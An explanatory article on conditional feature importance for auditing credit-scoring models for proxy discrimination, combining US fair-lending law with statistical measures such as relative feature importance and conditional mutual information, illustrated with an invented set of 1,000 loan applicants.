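# Conditional feature importance given race, sex and other protected attributes

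## Protected attributes, proxies and conditional importance

Conditional feature importance is a family of statistical measures of how much one input adds to a model's accuracy while other variables stay fixed. An auditor can apply it to any tabular model, which takes a row of facts about a person, such as income, debts and postcode, and returns a score or decision. Fixing race, sex or another legally protected characteristic helps the auditor distinguish an input that predicts well among people of the same group from one that predicts only because it reveals the group.

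The problem arises in consumer lending, where American lenders use models to predict which applicants will default but leave race out of the inputs. They do so mainly because of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the 1974 statute against discrimination in credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes the rules under ECOA. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a credit-scoring system to use age, within limits, but no other protected characteristic.

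Removing a protected attribute from a dataset leaves much of the information about it behind. Sharma (2026), who works at the online lender Upstart, points out in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can all carry this information. Researchers call this redundant encoding. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that trains a model on twenty years of repayment records. The records don't include skin colour, but other entries may correlate with it closely enough to stand in for it.

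How much information about a protected attribute remains in the other columns varies considerably between data sets. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict a protected attribute from the other columns of several public data sets. They measured each classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for gender in Adult, a data set on incomes, and 0.98 for race in a data set on violent crime rates, but only 0.79 for age in a German credit data set and 0.69 for race in COMPAS, a data set on reoffending.

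The same team then tested how a model uses such information. They relabelled every high-earning woman in Adult's training data as a low earner, trained a logistic regression without gender as an input, and evaluated it on unaltered test data. The share of actual high earners that the model identified differed between men and women by 55 percentage points, up from 8 before the relabelling. A comparable corruption of COMPAS, where the other columns predict race only weakly, made no significant difference. A model can learn to disadvantage a group without receiving group membership as an input, provided the other columns predict membership well enough.

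Deleting every column that correlates with race makes a model less accurate for everyone, because those columns are often relevant to the decision for good reasons. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst on this point. A lender also can't safely assume which groups a model will favour when it doesn't use protected attributes. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large American fintech platform. They found that loans to men and to Black borrowers earned lower profits than loans to other groups, which is consistent with easier terms for those borrowers. A lender therefore needs a way to find out, column by column, where the predictive value comes from.

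### Terms from law and statistics

A protected attribute, written S below, is a characteristic that law or policy forbids or restricts as a basis for decisions. ECOA's protected attributes are race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of certain consumer rights. Regulation B, the CFPB regulation that implements the statute, calls each of these a "prohibited basis".

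American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, either openly or through a proxy. The CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules* gives the example of a creditor who demands more paperwork from a minority applicant than from a similarly situated non-minority applicant. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, a minimum income for all borrowers is neutral on its face, but its legality depends on its effect on each group and the lender's reasons for it.

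The legal status of disparate impact in credit is currently in dispute. The CFPB's 2026 rule removed it as a ground of liability under ECOA, and civil rights and community groups sued in October (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The National Consumer Law Center, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws.

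The outcome (Y) is what the model is built to predict, here whether a borrower defaults, and the prediction is the score or decision that the model outputs. Feature importance is any measure of how much an input, or feature, matters to a model's performance. The most common version is permutation importance, in which the analyst shuffles one feature's values across all records, runs the model again and measures how much its error rises. If the error barely changes, the model was relying little on that feature.

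An auditor cannot audit a model with no race column by measuring the importance of race itself. König, Molnar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Relative Feature Importance* that a variable the model does not use has zero importance in their framework, whatever else the auditor holds fixed. The auditor must instead measure the importance of the columns the model does use, with race in the conditioning set, which is the set of variables held fixed during the measurement.

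The idea underneath is conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither carries any information about the other. For a feature X, an outcome Y and a protected attribute S, the condition is

P(Y | X, S) = P(Y | S).

In words, among people with the same value of S, the outcome Y is equally likely at every value of X, but X and Y may still be strongly associated in the population as a whole.

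"Proxy" has more than one meaning in this literature. Loosely, a proxy is any feature that correlates with a protected attribute. A stricter definition, which Sharma traces to the US Federal Reserve, also requires that the feature predict the outcome only through that correlation. A feature that meets this definition is a pure proxy. A partial proxy derives some of its predictive value from the protected attribute but also predicts the outcome among people who share the same value of that attribute.

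### A thousand loan applicants

An invented data set of 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B, illustrates these distinctions. The default rate is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. The lender records four yes-or-no features. For each feature, the table compares the default rates of applicants with and without it, ignoring the other three.

| Feature | Share of A / share of B with it | Default rate in A, with / without | Default rate in B, with / without | Default rate overall, with / without | Gap overall (points) | Gap within groups (points) |
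|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood flag | 20% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 40% / 40% | 36% / 24% | 12 | 0 |
| High debt | 50% / 50% | 30% / 10% | 50% / 30% | 40% / 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Low income | 20% / 80% | 28% / 18% | 42% / 32% | 39.2% / 20.8% | 18.4 | 10 |
| Job change | 50% / 50% | 30% / 10% | 30% / 50% | 30% / 30% | 0 | +20 in A, −20 in B |

These gaps describe associations in the data a model learns from, and readers can check them by hand. They are not importance scores, which depend on a particular model and its errors. The counts below are for the neighbourhood flag, which marks applicants from certain districts.

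| | Group A | Group B | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged neighbourhood | 20 defaults among 100 | 160 defaults among 400 | 180 defaults among 500 (36%) |
| Other neighbourhoods | 80 defaults among 400 | 40 defaults among 100 | 120 defaults among 500 (24%) |

In group A, 20% of applicants default whether or not they are flagged (20 in 100 and 80 in 400). In group B, 40% do (160 in 400 and 40 in 100). The 12-point gap appears only in the right-hand column, because four in five flagged applicants belong to group B and four in five of the others belong to group A. Default and neighbourhood are therefore conditionally independent given group, and the flag is a pure proxy for group.

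A lender using only this column would assign a 36% risk to everyone in a flagged neighbourhood and 24% to everyone else. The 100 flagged members of group A would look nearly twice as risky as they are, while the 100 members of group B who live elsewhere would get a score of 24% against a true rate of 40%. The average score would be 26.4% in group A and 33.6% in group B, so the lender would reproduce part of the difference between the groups without recording anyone's group.

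By contrast, half of each group has high debt, so knowing that an applicant has high debt does not help predict the applicant's group. The 20-point gap is therefore the same before and after conditioning on group.

Low income lies between these cases. Low earners default more often than other members of their own group, by 10 points, but they also come mostly from group B, whose members default more often at any given income. A short formula separates the two contributions. When the gap within groups is the same in A and B,

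overall gap = gap within groups + (difference in the share of B between applicants with and without the feature) × (excess default rate of B over A at the same value of the feature).

Group B makes up 80% of low earners and 20% of the rest, a difference of 0.6. At equal incomes, group B defaults 14 points more often than group A (42% against 28% among low earners, and 32% against 18% among the rest). The formula therefore gives 10 + 0.6 × 14 = 18.4 for low income. It gives 0 + 0.6 × 20 = 12 for the neighbourhood flag and 20 + 0 = 20 for high debt, where the shares do not differ. Low income is a partial proxy because 8.4 of its 18.4 points come from group membership, while the other 10 remain when comparing people within the same group.

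Applicants who recently changed jobs default at the same rate as those who did not, 30%, so anyone looking only at the whole population would discard job change as a feature. But job changers default 20 points more often within group A and 20 points less often within group B. This could happen if job moves were mostly layoffs in group A and mostly promotions in group B. The two effects cancel in the whole population because the groups are of equal size. They would also cancel if the auditor conditioned on group and then averaged the two signed gaps, so the auditor has to read the results group by group or use a measure that counts deviations in either direction.

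Conditioning on a protected attribute can therefore remove a feature's apparent relevance, reduce it, leave it unchanged or reveal relevance that was hidden. Auditors looking for proxies can easily overlook the last possibility.

It also makes the neighbourhood flag harder to judge. Suppose that half of each group are job changers, both in flagged neighbourhoods and elsewhere, and that the flag adds no information about default once group and job history are known. In flagged neighbourhoods, where most people belong to group B, job changers default at 30% and the rest at 42%. Elsewhere, job changers also default at 30%, but the rest default at only 18%. A model without access to race can therefore use the flag to treat a job change as a sign of lower risk in flagged neighbourhoods and higher risk elsewhere. Examining each column separately would not reveal this interaction, which is one reason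 auditors measure importance on the fitted model as well as inspecting tables of rates.

The example also shows why checking for correlation with race is not enough. Sharma's preferred standard, proxy capacity, measures how well a feature lets someone reconstruct the protected attribute. The neighbourhood flag and low income have identical proxy capacity, because in both cases 400 of the 500 applicants with the feature belong to group B. Yet only one of them helps predict default among applicants of the same group. Sharma objects to the stricter definition because it depends on the outcome, so a feature can be a proxy for one prediction task and not for another. That objection is fair for someone who must approve or reject columns before any particular model exists. But the dependence is useful to an auditor who already has a model and an outcome, and needs to know what the column contributes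 to that prediction.

The distinction is also relevant to law. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes that creditors can and do consider variables that stand in for race, and that intuition suggests the law tolerates them because they correlate strongly with repayment. The neighbourhood row gives a reason to be wary of that intuition, since neighbourhood does correlate with repayment, but entirely because of group membership.

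### From strata to any conditioning set

The comparison in the last column of the table is much older than machine learning. Statisticians routinely sort cases into strata, which are sets of cases that share a value of some background variable, and compare only within each stratum. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) motivates its method with a medical example from a 1998 study by Silber and Rosenbaum. Hospitals that take many serious cases have more complications after surgery and more deaths. The resulting correlation could suggest that the complications kill patients, but it disappeared among patients with similarly severe illnesses. Complication rates are related to severity in the same way that the neighbourhood flag is related to group.

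Strobl and colleagues applied this reasoning to random forests, models that combine the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Leo Breiman had introduced permutation importance for these models in 2001. By the mid-2000s biologists were using it to identify relevant genes, and simulations suggested that it was unreliable when predictors were correlated.

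Part of the problem, as Strobl and colleagues explained, is that shuffling X across all records breaks its links with the other predictors as well as its link with the outcome, Y. Either break can raise the model's error, but only the link with the outcome is of interest. They therefore shuffled X only among records that agree on the other predictors, which preserves the correlations between predictors and tests whether X and Y are conditionally independent given the rest. Grouping the records is straightforward when the predictors to hold fixed are categorical, as race and sex usually are. For continuous predictors, they divided the records into cells using the cut-points that each tree had already learned.

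One test of the method used simulated data with twelve predictors, four of which were strongly correlated with one another (at 0.9). One of those four had no effect on the outcome. Ordinary shuffling greatly overstated the importance of the correlated predictors. Shuffling within cells came much closer to the true pattern, but still overstated the importance of correlated predictors with small or zero effects. The method had a modest practical effect on real data, which consisted of 310 amino acid sequences with 104 candidate predictors. One property rose from eleventh to seventh in the ranking, overtaking two others that had ranked higher partly because they were correlated with influential variables.

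Conditional and unconditional importance suit different questions. A later letter on terminology, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, describes the high scores of correlated but ineffective predictors as "not outright wrong", since there is more than one concept of importance when predictors overlap. It also acknowledges that the name "conditional" may mislead. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, made the choice adjustable with a threshold that moves the measure towards the conditional or the unconditional end. In the lender's case, the neighbourhood flag should count if the question is which columns drive the model's accuracy across all 1,000 applicants, but not if the question is what the flag contributes among applicants of the same group.

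The forest method was limited to predictors in the model, and a lender's model does not contain race. König and colleagues removed this restriction in 2020 with relative feature importance, which lets the auditor condition on any set of variables, including ones unavailable during training. They demonstrated it on 100,000 simulated records in which a background variable C influenced the outcome. They withheld C and fitted a linear regression to three features. One feature was unrelated to C. Another affected the outcome directly and was correlated with C. The third was a noisy copy of C and had no effect of its own.

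The regression gave that copy a substantial coefficient, 0.67, because it was the best available substitute for the missing variable, so the copy appeared relevant under ordinary permutation importance. When König and colleagues conditioned on C, the copy's importance vanished, the importance of the feature with a direct effect fell but stayed above zero, and the unrelated feature's importance did not change. These results match the neighbourhood, income and debt rows of the table, with C in place of race. The simulation has no counterpart to the job-change row because all its effects are linear and none changes direction with C.

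## Choosing what to explain and what to condition on

Before computing anything, an auditor chooses a response and a conditioning set, and either choice can determine whether a feature looks irrelevant or decisive. The response is the quantity that a feature should be informative about, which can be the outcome or the model's prediction.

### Outcome or prediction

Suppose again that the lender uses only the neighbourhood flag, so its model scores applicants from flagged neighbourhoods at 0.36 and everyone else at 0.24. The flag does not predict default within either group, but it fully determines the score. Two members of group A who differ only in whether their neighbourhood is flagged receive scores 0.12 apart, although their risk is the same.

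Whether to explain the prediction or the data depends on who needs the explanation. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gives loan applicants as an example of people who need the prediction explained, because they want to know why the model produced a particular score. Its example for explaining the data is scientific discovery, where researchers use the model only to learn which variables matter. An auditor often needs both. Explaining the outcome shows whether the lender has a statistical reason to use the flag among applicants of the same group, and explaining the prediction shows whether the flag is changing their scores.

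Permutation importance and its relatives fall between the two, because they are based on the model's error, which depends on both the prediction and the outcome. *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (König, 2023) therefore treats performance as a third thing to explain. If an auditor shuffled the neighbourhood flag separately within each group, about 320 of the 1,000 applicants would receive a different score, but the model's expected error would stay the same because the flag does not predict default within either group. A feature with zero importance can therefore still affect predictions. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) distinguishes measures that compare predictions with the true labels from measures that compare them with the model's own full output. Only the second kind would detect the 320 changed scores.

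König also separates changing an input from observing it. For a model that diagnoses disease, "Does the model's mechanism rely on gender?" is about what happens when someone changes only the gender entry. "Is the diagnosis correlated with gender?" is about the diagnoses that men and women receive. The neighbourhood model's mechanism does not rely on group, since group is not an input, but its scores are correlated with group because members of group B receive higher scores on average.

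Some statisticians doubt that the choice of response matters this much. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) call the distinction between the two kinds of measure artificial. They show that, for an ideal predictor, the average squared change in the prediction when a feature is removed equals the rise in squared error. If the model has learned the true relationship, both kinds of measure therefore identify the same features as important.

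This result doesn't apply to the neighbourhood model because the auditor conditions on group, which the model never received. The model's predictions, 0.36 and 0.24, are still the best possible from the flag alone. If group were an input, the ideal model would ignore the flag and score everyone in group A at 0.20 and everyone in group B at 0.40, so the two answers would agree. They differ because the lender leaves the protected attribute out, so auditors of lending models should expect the choice to matter.

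The auditor must also decide which model to study. In their R package *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm that would produce a somewhat different model from each new sample, and to the process that generates the data. An audit of a deployed scorecard concerns the fitted model. A measure that retrains the model without a feature describes the algorithm, and the retrained model may make up for the missing feature in ways that the deployed one cannot.

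### What to hold fixed

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the choice of conditioning set with a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor may ask whether a biomarker is associated with a disease, whether it is still needed when all the others are available, or whether a particular set of the others could replace it. Each question requires a different importance score.

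The smallest conditioning set useful to an auditor contains only the protected attributes. Conditioning on them shows whether a feature is informative among applicants of the same group, and so whether it is more than a pure proxy for group membership.

Conditioning on every other feature as well as group shows whether the column adds any information that group and the remaining columns do not. This helps a lender decide which columns to stop collecting, but it can mislead someone looking for proxies. Suppose the lender records high debt twice, once from a credit bureau and once from the application form, and the two columns always agree. Given group alone, each column has its full 20-point gap in default rates. Given group and the other column, neither has any gap, because no applicant has high debt in one column and not in the other. An auditor who reads the two zeros as evidence about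 debt will wrongly conclude that debt has no bearing on default.

The duplicate need not be exact. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, one feature equals the outcome and a second is the same feature with a little noise added. The second predicts the outcome very well alone but adds nothing once the first is known. Reyero Lobo and colleagues want every importance measure to be zero exactly when a feature adds nothing to all the others. However, they assume that no column is an exact function of the rest, and they suggest filtering out repeats or choosing one representative. They also accept that discounting shared information suits only some purposes. In predicting house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap, yet both are useful.

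*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear (strongly correlated with one another). Random differences in sampling and tie-breaking can make a trained model rely first on any one of the correlated features. Instead of ranking overlapping columns, it is safer to assess them as a group or to condition on the protected attributes without the duplicates.

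A third possible set contains the protected attributes and the accepted grounds for the decision, such as income. Conditioning on this set shows whether a feature is informative among applicants who belong to the same group and are alike on those grounds. König and colleagues call the accepted variables "resolving", and *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) calls them "admissible". Both terms rest on the causal idea that a protected attribute may legitimately influence a decision through some routes and not others.

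König and colleagues turn this into a comparison of two importance scores. The auditor measures a feature's importance with only the accepted grounds fixed, then measures it again with the protected attribute fixed as well. If the score changes, the feature must have an association with the protected attribute that the accepted grounds do not account for.

In a test of the comparison on 100,000 simulated records, an unwanted influence, which could stand for race, reached the outcome by two routes. One went through an accepted variable and then a first feature, and the other went only through a second feature. A linear regression relied on the two features and gave almost no weight to the unwanted influence or the accepted variable. Conditioning on the unwanted influence alone lowered the importance of both features, so either could have looked suspect. Once the accepted variable was fixed,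 also conditioning on the unwanted influence did not change the first feature's importance but lowered the second's further, because only the second feature carried unwanted influence that the accepted variable could not explain.

Adding variables to the conditioning set doesn't always make the test stricter. In *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025) warn against conditioning on a common effect of the feature and the outcome, because this can create an association between them where none existed. For example, both the feature and a default could lower a credit score updated after the loan began. Among borrowers with the same updated score, those without the feature would then be more likely to have defaulted, since something else must have lowered their score. Columns recorded after the outcome therefore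 don't belong in the conditioning set.

### Conditional mutual information

Conditional mutual information puts these comparisons on a common scale. It measures how much knowing X improves a prediction of Y for someone who already knows S. *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021) gives a general formula, which in the present notation is

I(X; Y | S) = Σ P(x, y, s) log₂ [ P(y | x, s) / P(y | s) ],

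where the sum runs over every combination of values. If X adds nothing, the two probabilities in the brackets are equal and every logarithm is zero. The measure is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given S. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin.

Replacing the variables in the formula changes the question. Writing Ŷ for the prediction, an auditor can compute four quantities for the model that uses only the neighbourhood flag:

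- I(X; Y | S), between feature and outcome given the protected attribute, is 0. The flag does not help predict default within groups.
- I(X; Ŷ | S), between feature and prediction given the protected attribute, is 0.72 bits. This is all the information the flag contains within a group, because each score corresponds to one value of the flag.
- I(S; Ŷ | X), between protected attribute and prediction given all the model's inputs, is 0. It is 0 for any model that computes its score from those inputs alone, so it bears on direct use and cannot reveal a proxy.
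- I(X; S | other features), between feature and protected attribute given the remaining inputs, is 0.28 bits. This model has no other inputs, so the figure is simply what the flag reveals about group.

The second quantity shows that the flag affects the score but not by how much. It would still be 0.72 bits if the two scores were 0.31 and 0.30. An auditor who cares about the size of the effect should also report the difference in scores, which is 12 points here.

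The same calculation for each of the four features in the invented data gives the following values, in bits.

| Feature | Information about default, all applicants | Information about default, given group | Information about group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood flag | 0.012 | 0 | 0.278 |
| High debt | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0 |
| Low income | 0.029 | 0.006 | 0.278 |
| Job change | 0 | 0.039 | 0 |

Job change and high debt have the same conditional mutual information given group. This measure ignores the direction of an effect, so the opposite effects of job change in the two groups do not cancel, although they did in the average of signed gaps.

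Low income looks weaker on this scale than in percentage points. Within groups, it retains 10 of its 18.4 points but only about a fifth of its information, mainly because information grows roughly with the square of a gap. The share of a feature's value that comes from group therefore depends on the scale, so an auditor should report both.

A positive value given group can also come from unique information, synergistic information or both. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) uses a method that divides the information two variables hold about a third into parts unique to each, a redundant part available from either, and a synergistic part available only from both together. Conditional mutual information given group is the sum of the feature's unique part and the synergistic part. Job change has no information about default by itself, so its 0.039 bits are entirely synergistic, and a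 model can use them only if it has group or a stand-in for group. The neighbourhood flag has no unique or synergistic information, so all of its 0.012 bits are redundant with group, which is another way to define a pure proxy.

This mixture suits some purposes better than others. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) recommends the conditional measure over plain mutual information for choosing a model's inputs. *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* rejects generic measures such as plain mutual information for scoring a feature's effects on accuracy and discrimination, and builds its scores from the separate parts instead.

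### Four meanings of "irrelevant"

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, offer a framework for stating such questions precisely. A classical statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, which states what it would mean for an effect to be absent. Raskutti et al. ask for an equivalent statement of what it would mean for a feature to have no importance, and they distinguish four kinds of such statement.

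A feature is statistically irrelevant if it is independent of the response, either on its own (the marginal version) or given the other features (the conditional version). It is irrelevant in the risk-based sense if the best model of a chosen type predicts equally well without it. It is functionally irrelevant if changing it while leaving the other inputs alone never changes the model's output. It is causally irrelevant if intervening to change it in the world would not change the distribution of the response.

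The framework also covers fairness criteria. Raskutti and colleagues treat each one as a requirement that the protected attribute be irrelevant in one of these senses, usually irrelevant to the prediction. The last column below shows the criteria applied to the model that uses only the neighbourhood flag.

| Fairness criterion | What it requires | Kind of irrelevance | Neighbourhood model |
|---|---|---|---|
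| Demographic parity | Predictions are independent of group | Marginal statistical | Fails |
| Equalised odds | Predictions are independent of group among people with the same outcome | Conditional statistical | Fails |
| Equality of opportunity | The same, for one outcome only | Conditional statistical | Fails |
| Proxy fairness | A feature reveals nothing about group beyond the other features | Conditional statistical, with group as the response | Fails |
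| Individual fairness | Similar people receive similar predictions | Local functional | Passes, in the version described below |
| Counterfactual fairness | Intervening on group would not change predictions | Causal | Depends on whether group affects where people live |

The entry for individual fairness should be read with caution because it uses a narrow definition. Raskutti and colleagues require that the prediction not respond to small changes in the protected attribute, so any model without that attribute as an input automatically meets this requirement. But two people in group A with the same risk and different addresses receive different scores, which is unfair on a broader reading of "similar people".

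The criteria in the table test whether the protected attribute is irrelevant. None of them corresponds to I(X; Y | S), which a conditional importance audit uses to test whether another feature predicts the outcome within groups. A feature can remain relevant in such an audit and still contribute to a violation of demographic parity, as low income does.

Raskutti and colleagues prove conditions under which the four meanings coincide. Functional and conditional statistical irrelevance agree if the features determine the outcome exactly, the function is smooth enough and no feature is redundant given the others. Lending data don't meet these conditions, because people with identical files can have different outcomes and loan files contain overlapping columns.

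Risk-based and conditional statistical irrelevance agree if the chosen type of model is rich enough to represent the true probabilities and the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Squared error generally detects only changes in the average outcome, but that is enough for a yes-or-no outcome such as default, because the average is the probability. The condition on the model is harder to meet. A regression that adds separate effects for group and job change would give job change a coefficient of zero, because its effects in the two groups cancel, and would predict no worse without it. A model that allowed the effect to differ by group would use it. A model that is too simple can also make a feature seem relevant when it adds no information. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is the square of one feature, and a second column contains that square. The second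 column adds no information to the first, but a linear model predicts worse without it.

Marginal statistical and causal irrelevance coincide if the feature's values are assigned at random, as in a clinical trial. Race and neighbourhood are not assigned at random, so an auditor cannot infer causation from association without further assumptions.

The remaining comparison is between a feature alone and the same feature given the others. If the features are independent of one another, a feature that is irrelevant given the others is also irrelevant alone. But a feature that is irrelevant alone can still be relevant given the others, as the exclusive-or function shows. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the outcome is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Either coin alone leaves the outcome at even odds, but the two together determine it. Job change and group show a weaker version of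 this pattern, except that group also predicts default by itself. An auditor who screens features one at a time and discards those unrelated to default would discard job change.

Raskutti and colleagues also ran standard methods on ten kinds of simulated data, each with six structured features and twelve of pure noise. In one kind, the structured features came in nearly identical pairs. The response depended on both members of each pair, so permutation importance gave all six features high scores. Leave-one-covariate-out, which retrains the model without each feature in turn, gave them low scores, close to those of the noise features, because the model could still use the other member of the pair. Two methods may therefore disagree on the same data only because they define irrelevance differently.

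### Contributions to group disparity

Another family of importance measures uses the model's bias instead of its error. In *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026) permute or remove one feature, retrain the model and record the change in a bias metric, such as the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions. A negative score means that bias falls without the feature.

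On the Adult income data set, with gender as the protected attribute, the indicator for being a husband had the most negative score. Weekly working hours harmed fairness but were also highly important for accuracy. On the German credit data, the duration and amount of the loan improved accuracy without harming fairness. Little and colleagues acknowledge that the permutation score, too, may miss a feature's contribution if other features carry the same information.

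These scores show which columns widen the gap between groups, not which columns lack predictive value within groups. In the invented data, a model that used only the neighbourhood flag would produce average scores 7.2 points apart. A model that used only low income would give group A an average of 24.5% and group B 35.5%, a gap of 11 points. A lender that removed columns in order of disparity would therefore discard low income first and keep the flag. But low income helps predict default among applicants of the same group, while the flag is purely a proxy for group membership.

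Two related methods use the Shapley value, which averages a feature's added contribution over the orders in which features can be revealed. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) uses it to divide a difference between groups among the features responsible. König and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*, use it to identify the features through which information about a protected attribute enters a model. In a hypothetical scenario adapted from census data, where race affected income partly through marital status and occupation, the method identified the correct routes. Such results help an auditor decide which features to examine, but they don't establish whether a feature has predictive value apart from race.

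### From question to measure

In the table, "relative feature importance" is the rise in the model's error when the auditor resamples a feature while preserving its relation to the conditioning set. Ewald and colleagues point out that it can also be positive because resampling breaks the feature's links with inputs outside that set. To check directly whether the feature helps predict the outcome beyond the conditioning set, the auditor can train one model on that set alone and another with the feature added, then compare their errors.

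| Auditor's question | Response | Conditioning set | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the feature help predict default among people of the same group? | Outcome | Protected attributes | Conditional mutual information, or the fall in error when the feature joins a model of the protected attributes alone |
| Does the deployed model gain accuracy from the feature within groups? | Performance | Protected attributes | Relative feature importance |
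| Does the feature change scores within groups? | Prediction | Protected attributes | Change in score when the auditor resamples the feature within groups |
| Does the column add anything the others lack? | Outcome | Protected attributes and all other features | Increase in error after retraining without the column, with duplicates treated as a group |
| Is the feature informative among people alike on accepted grounds? | Outcome | Protected attributes and accepted grounds | Conditional mutual information, or the fall in error when the feature joins a model of the conditioning set |
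| Does the feature's importance depend on group in ways that accepted grounds do not explain? | Performance | Accepted grounds, first without and then with the protected attributes | Change in relative feature importance |
| Does the model respond to the protected attribute itself? | Prediction | All other inputs | Test of direct use |
| Does the column reveal group membership that the others do not? | Protected attribute | All other features | Conditional mutual information |
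| Does the column widen the gap between groups? | Group disparity in predictions | None | Fair feature importance score |

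## Shuffling a feature within groups

Relative feature importance works like ordinary permutation importance, except that the auditor restricts which people can exchange values. To find out what a column contributes among people of the same group, the auditor shuffles it only among those people:

1. Take the model as the lender uses it, without retraining it.
2. Collect records from outside the training data, with each person's outcome and protected attributes, and compute the model's average error on them.
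3. Sort the records by protected attribute. If the conditioning set contains both race and sex, each combination of the two forms its own group.
4. Shuffle one feature's values within each group and leave every other column alone.
5. Run the model on the altered records and compute the error again. Repeat with fresh shuffles, average the results and subtract the original error.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 while shuffling across all records, and compare the two scores.

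The lender's model that uses only the neighbourhood flag gives scores of 0.36 and 0.24. Its squared error, the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), averages 0.2064 over the 1,000 applicants.

In the original data, 180 of the 300 defaulters live in flagged neighbourhoods. Shuffling across everyone reassigns the 500 flags at random, so on average only 150 defaulters get one. Each flag that moves from a defaulter to a non-defaulter adds 0.00024 to the average error, so moving 30 adds 0.0072.

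After a shuffle within groups, group A's 100 flags still cover, on average, a fifth of its 100 defaulters, and group B's 400 flags still cover four-fifths of its 200 defaulters. The total is 20 + 160 = 180 flagged defaulters, as before, so the average rise in error is 0. A single shuffle will rarely give exactly 180. Its score will typically be about 0.0014 above or below zero, which is why step 5 repeats the shuffle. Averaging 100 shuffles reduces the typical deviation to 0.00014.

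For a model with one yes-or-no input, a short formula gives the expected score in any group:

2 × (difference between the model's two scores) × (share with the feature) × (share without it) × (difference in default rates).

Averaging the formula over groups A and B gives the within-group score, while treating all 1,000 applicants as one group gives the ordinary score. The table shows the formula's results for four models, each trained on one column of the invented data.

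| Model's only input | Model's score, with / without | Rise in error, shuffled across everyone | Rise in error, shuffled within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood flag | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.0072 | 0 |
| High debt | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| Low income | 0.392 / 0.208 | 0.0169 | 0.0059 |
| Job change | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Low income keeps about a third of its importance. Job change has zero importance both ways because a model with no other input gives everyone the same score.

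### The definition and its two theorems

Write f for the model, L for the loss (the error on one record), X for the feature of interest and G for the conditioning set. Let R be the model's other inputs, and U the part of R that lies outside G. The relative feature importance of X given G is

RFI(X | G) = E[L(Y, f(X̃, R))] − E[L(Y, f(X, R))],

where E denotes an average over the population and X̃ is a replacement for X. The replacement must meet two conditions. Given G, it has the same distribution as X, and it is independent of both Y and U. Shuffling within groups meets both when G contains only the protected attributes. If G is empty, the definition gives ordinary permutation importance. If G contains all the model's other inputs, it gives the conditional importance that Strobl and colleagues developed for random forests.

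König and colleagues prove two theorems about these scores. According to the first, a nonzero score means that X is associated in the data with the outcome or with the unconditioned inputs U, even after G is known, and that the model's prediction changes with X when the other inputs stay fixed.

The proof is by contrapositive. If X is independent of the pair (Y, U) given G, replacing X by X̃ leaves the joint distribution of inputs and outcome unchanged, so a fixed model's average error is also unchanged and the score is zero. If the prediction never responds to X, replacing X changes no prediction and so no error, and the score is again zero. A nonzero score therefore rules out both cases.

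The second theorem applies when the auditor adds variables S to the conditioning set G. If RFI(X | G) differs from RFI(X | G and S), then X and S must be associated given G. Otherwise S would carry no information about X beyond G, and both ways of resampling would draw replacement values from the same distribution. The neighbourhood flag must therefore be associated with group, because its score drops from 0.0072 to 0. The converse does not hold, because a feature can be associated with group without its score changing.

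### Nonzero scores without a link to the outcome

Under the first theorem, a feature can have a positive score only because it is associated with other inputs. König and colleagues give the example of two perfectly correlated features that are unrelated to the outcome. A model could add the difference between them to its prediction without losing accuracy, because the difference is always zero until someone shuffles one of them.

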